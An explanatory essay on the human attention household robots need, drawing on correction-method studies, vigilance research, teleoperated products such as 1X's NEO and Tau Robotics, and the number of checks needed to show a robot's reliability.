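Ge and colleagues tested this on four tasks, including putting a brush in a cup. Robots that had learned from 50 successful demonstrations of each task succeeded in 37.5% of ordinary attempts on average, but never when they started from a failure. Adding 300 recordings of people succeeding raised the average for ordinary attempts to 45%, but the robots still never succeeded from a failed start. Recorded recoveries had little effect without any steered ones. Robots trained that way succeeded from a failed start 5% of the time with the brush and 10% of the time at sweeping a table. Robots trained with the full method, which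 combined 300 recorded recoveries with 50 steered ones, recovered more often than robots trained only on steered recoveries.

At the measured rate, a recorded recovery takes a tenth as long as a steered one. The full set of 350 has 300 recorded recoveries and 50 steered ones, so it takes as long as 80 steered recoveries. That saves about three quarters of the time needed to steer all 350.

### Watching without acting

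A method can need very few corrections and still take up all of someone's attention. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the operator wears a headset that shows the robot's planned path for the next second and a half, so they can take over before the robot makes a mistake.

After only five attempts with corrections in each condition, one type of policy succeeded 70.3% of the time on average, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. A pretrained vision-language-action model reached 76.9%, compared with 57.8%. The headset's preview makes mistakes easier to anticipate, but it changes twice a second and the operator has to follow it throughout every attempt, so it doesn't reduce the time spent watching.

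People are not good at watching for occasional events over long periods. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in equal steps for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching simulated luggage for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If people watching a robot missed its failures at the same rates, a 50-fold reduction in failures, from 50% of attempts to 1%, would reduce unnoticed failures only about 12-fold, from 3.5% of attempts to 0.3%.

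These were laboratory tasks, and a family clearing up after dinner has more to look at than people watching a pointer. But the same problem has occurred with real machines. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the person at the wheel, whose job was to monitor the car, had been looking at a phone.

A robot could request feedback at set moments so that people don't have to keep watching it, but this feedback may be less informative. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared requested feedback with feedback that participants gave on their own initiative as a robot moved near them in virtual reality. The feedback they volunteered better reflected how safe they felt. People who can comment at any time can react to the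 moment that bothered them, but they have to be paying attention when it happens.

### Who is steering the home robots

Companies that sell household robots still use a great deal of human attention. The best-known example is NEO, a humanoid that 1X sells for $20,000 or rents for $499 a month. According to 1X's product page, NEO "works autonomously by default", but for a chore it doesn't know, the owner can schedule a 1X employee to guide it remotely. The page doesn't give the share of work these employees do.

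In a test by the Wall Street Journal in October 2025, a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset steered NEO through every task, Fortune (2025) reported. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said at the time that the company hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026. A month later, Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, saw a "major gap" between that goal and what NEO could do.

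Later reports suggest that the gap had narrowed less than 1X hoped. A video from the summer of 2026 showed NEO's new hands picking grapes and changing light bulbs, but 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, cites WIRED's reporting that engineers had programmed some of the movements in advance or controlled them remotely. In October the Russian magazine Computerra (2026) still described human operators as part of the product and reported Børnich's view that they would do a considerable share of the work at first. Much of the magazine's evidence dates from 2025, however. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* says the first deliveries to private customers in the United States are planned for the end of 2026.

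Another company, Tau Robotics, doesn't claim that its robots are autonomous. It cleans homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour, according to *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026). It usually sends two robots, and a person at a central location operates each one with some help from AI. The customer doesn't have to supervise the robots, but each hour of robot work takes an hour of an operator's attention. If the $30 covers both robots, it comes to $15 per operator-hour, before the cost of the robots and the van.

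These operators are also teachers, since companies use recordings of their work to train later models, and some operators are employed only for this. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who can spend eight hours a day steering a robot as it pours a cup of coffee over and over. Such work counts as supervision today, but it could reduce how much supervision later robots need.

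Progress is hard to judge from the companies' own videos. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) examined ten videos from six robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously. One was partly labelled, five had no such statement, and Token Runner couldn't check the last, from 1X. None indicated when a person was steering. A viewer of most of these videos therefore can't tell whether the human attention per robot-hour was zero minutes or sixty. The sample is small, though, and a missing label doesn't mean that someone was steering.

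### Whether the attention can fall to zero

The main argument for expecting teaching to take very little human attention is that robots can share skills, so the teaching time per home shrinks as more homes use a skill. Sharing also helps with rare situations. Something that happens in one home once in 30 years happens about once a day across 10,000 homes, so a company would soon have plenty of examples, and a remote operator could deal with the first few.

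Pretrained models can also replace some of the teaching. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's Astra model controls a humanoid by choosing from a library of skills such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The robot tidied an unfamiliar kitchen without any training for it. 1X goes further in a press release, saying that its robot NEO can collect its own data and has ironed a shirt and opened a sliding door without any examples of those tasks.

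Even corrections don't always need a person. Wang and colleagues' SimPT saves the state of a simulation at each stage of a task. When the robot fails, a planning program returns to one of the saved states and finishes the task from there, without anyone watching or taking over. The planner completed 98.9% of failed attempts. Across seven tasks, robots that learned from these corrections using HG-DAgger succeeded 82% of the time, up from 67%.

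All three examples still relied on people to define the task. SimPT uses the simulator's exact record of where everything is and a success test that people wrote beforehand. The request in the HomeBody kitchen left little to interpret, because it told the robot to put the coffee bags in the middle and throw away the milk and juice cartons that had gone bad. These methods save much more work in teaching a robot how to do a task than in telling it what the task is.

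The opposing argument is that some attention will always be necessary, because families differ and change their minds. A robot can't learn from other households that this family's jigsaw goes on the piano. Amin and colleagues' limit on surprises also assumes that people's wishes stay the same. If those wishes change, the robot could go on surprising people indefinitely.

This minimum could still be small. If a family changed one relevant habit every week and took ten seconds to tell the robot, they would spend less than nine minutes a year doing so. Remembering to mention the change is harder. For example, someone who gives up on a jigsaw may not think to tell the robot until it has tidied around the puzzle for a week.

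Checking a robot's work could take much longer than telling it what to do. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, someone has to check 299 attempts in a row without finding a failure, because a robot with a 1% failure rate would pass 299 checks only 5% of the time. For a failure rate of 0.1%, the number rises to 2,995. This assumes that the checker notices every failure and that the attempts are typical of later ones.

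A company can run these checks for a skill that all its customers use, but a family would have to check its own customs. Doing 299 checks at one table a day would take about ten months, and the family would have to start again whenever an update changed the robot's behaviour. Most families wouldn't do this for a jigsaw, where an occasional mistake is tolerable, but they might want that much evidence before leaving a robot alone with a gas hob.
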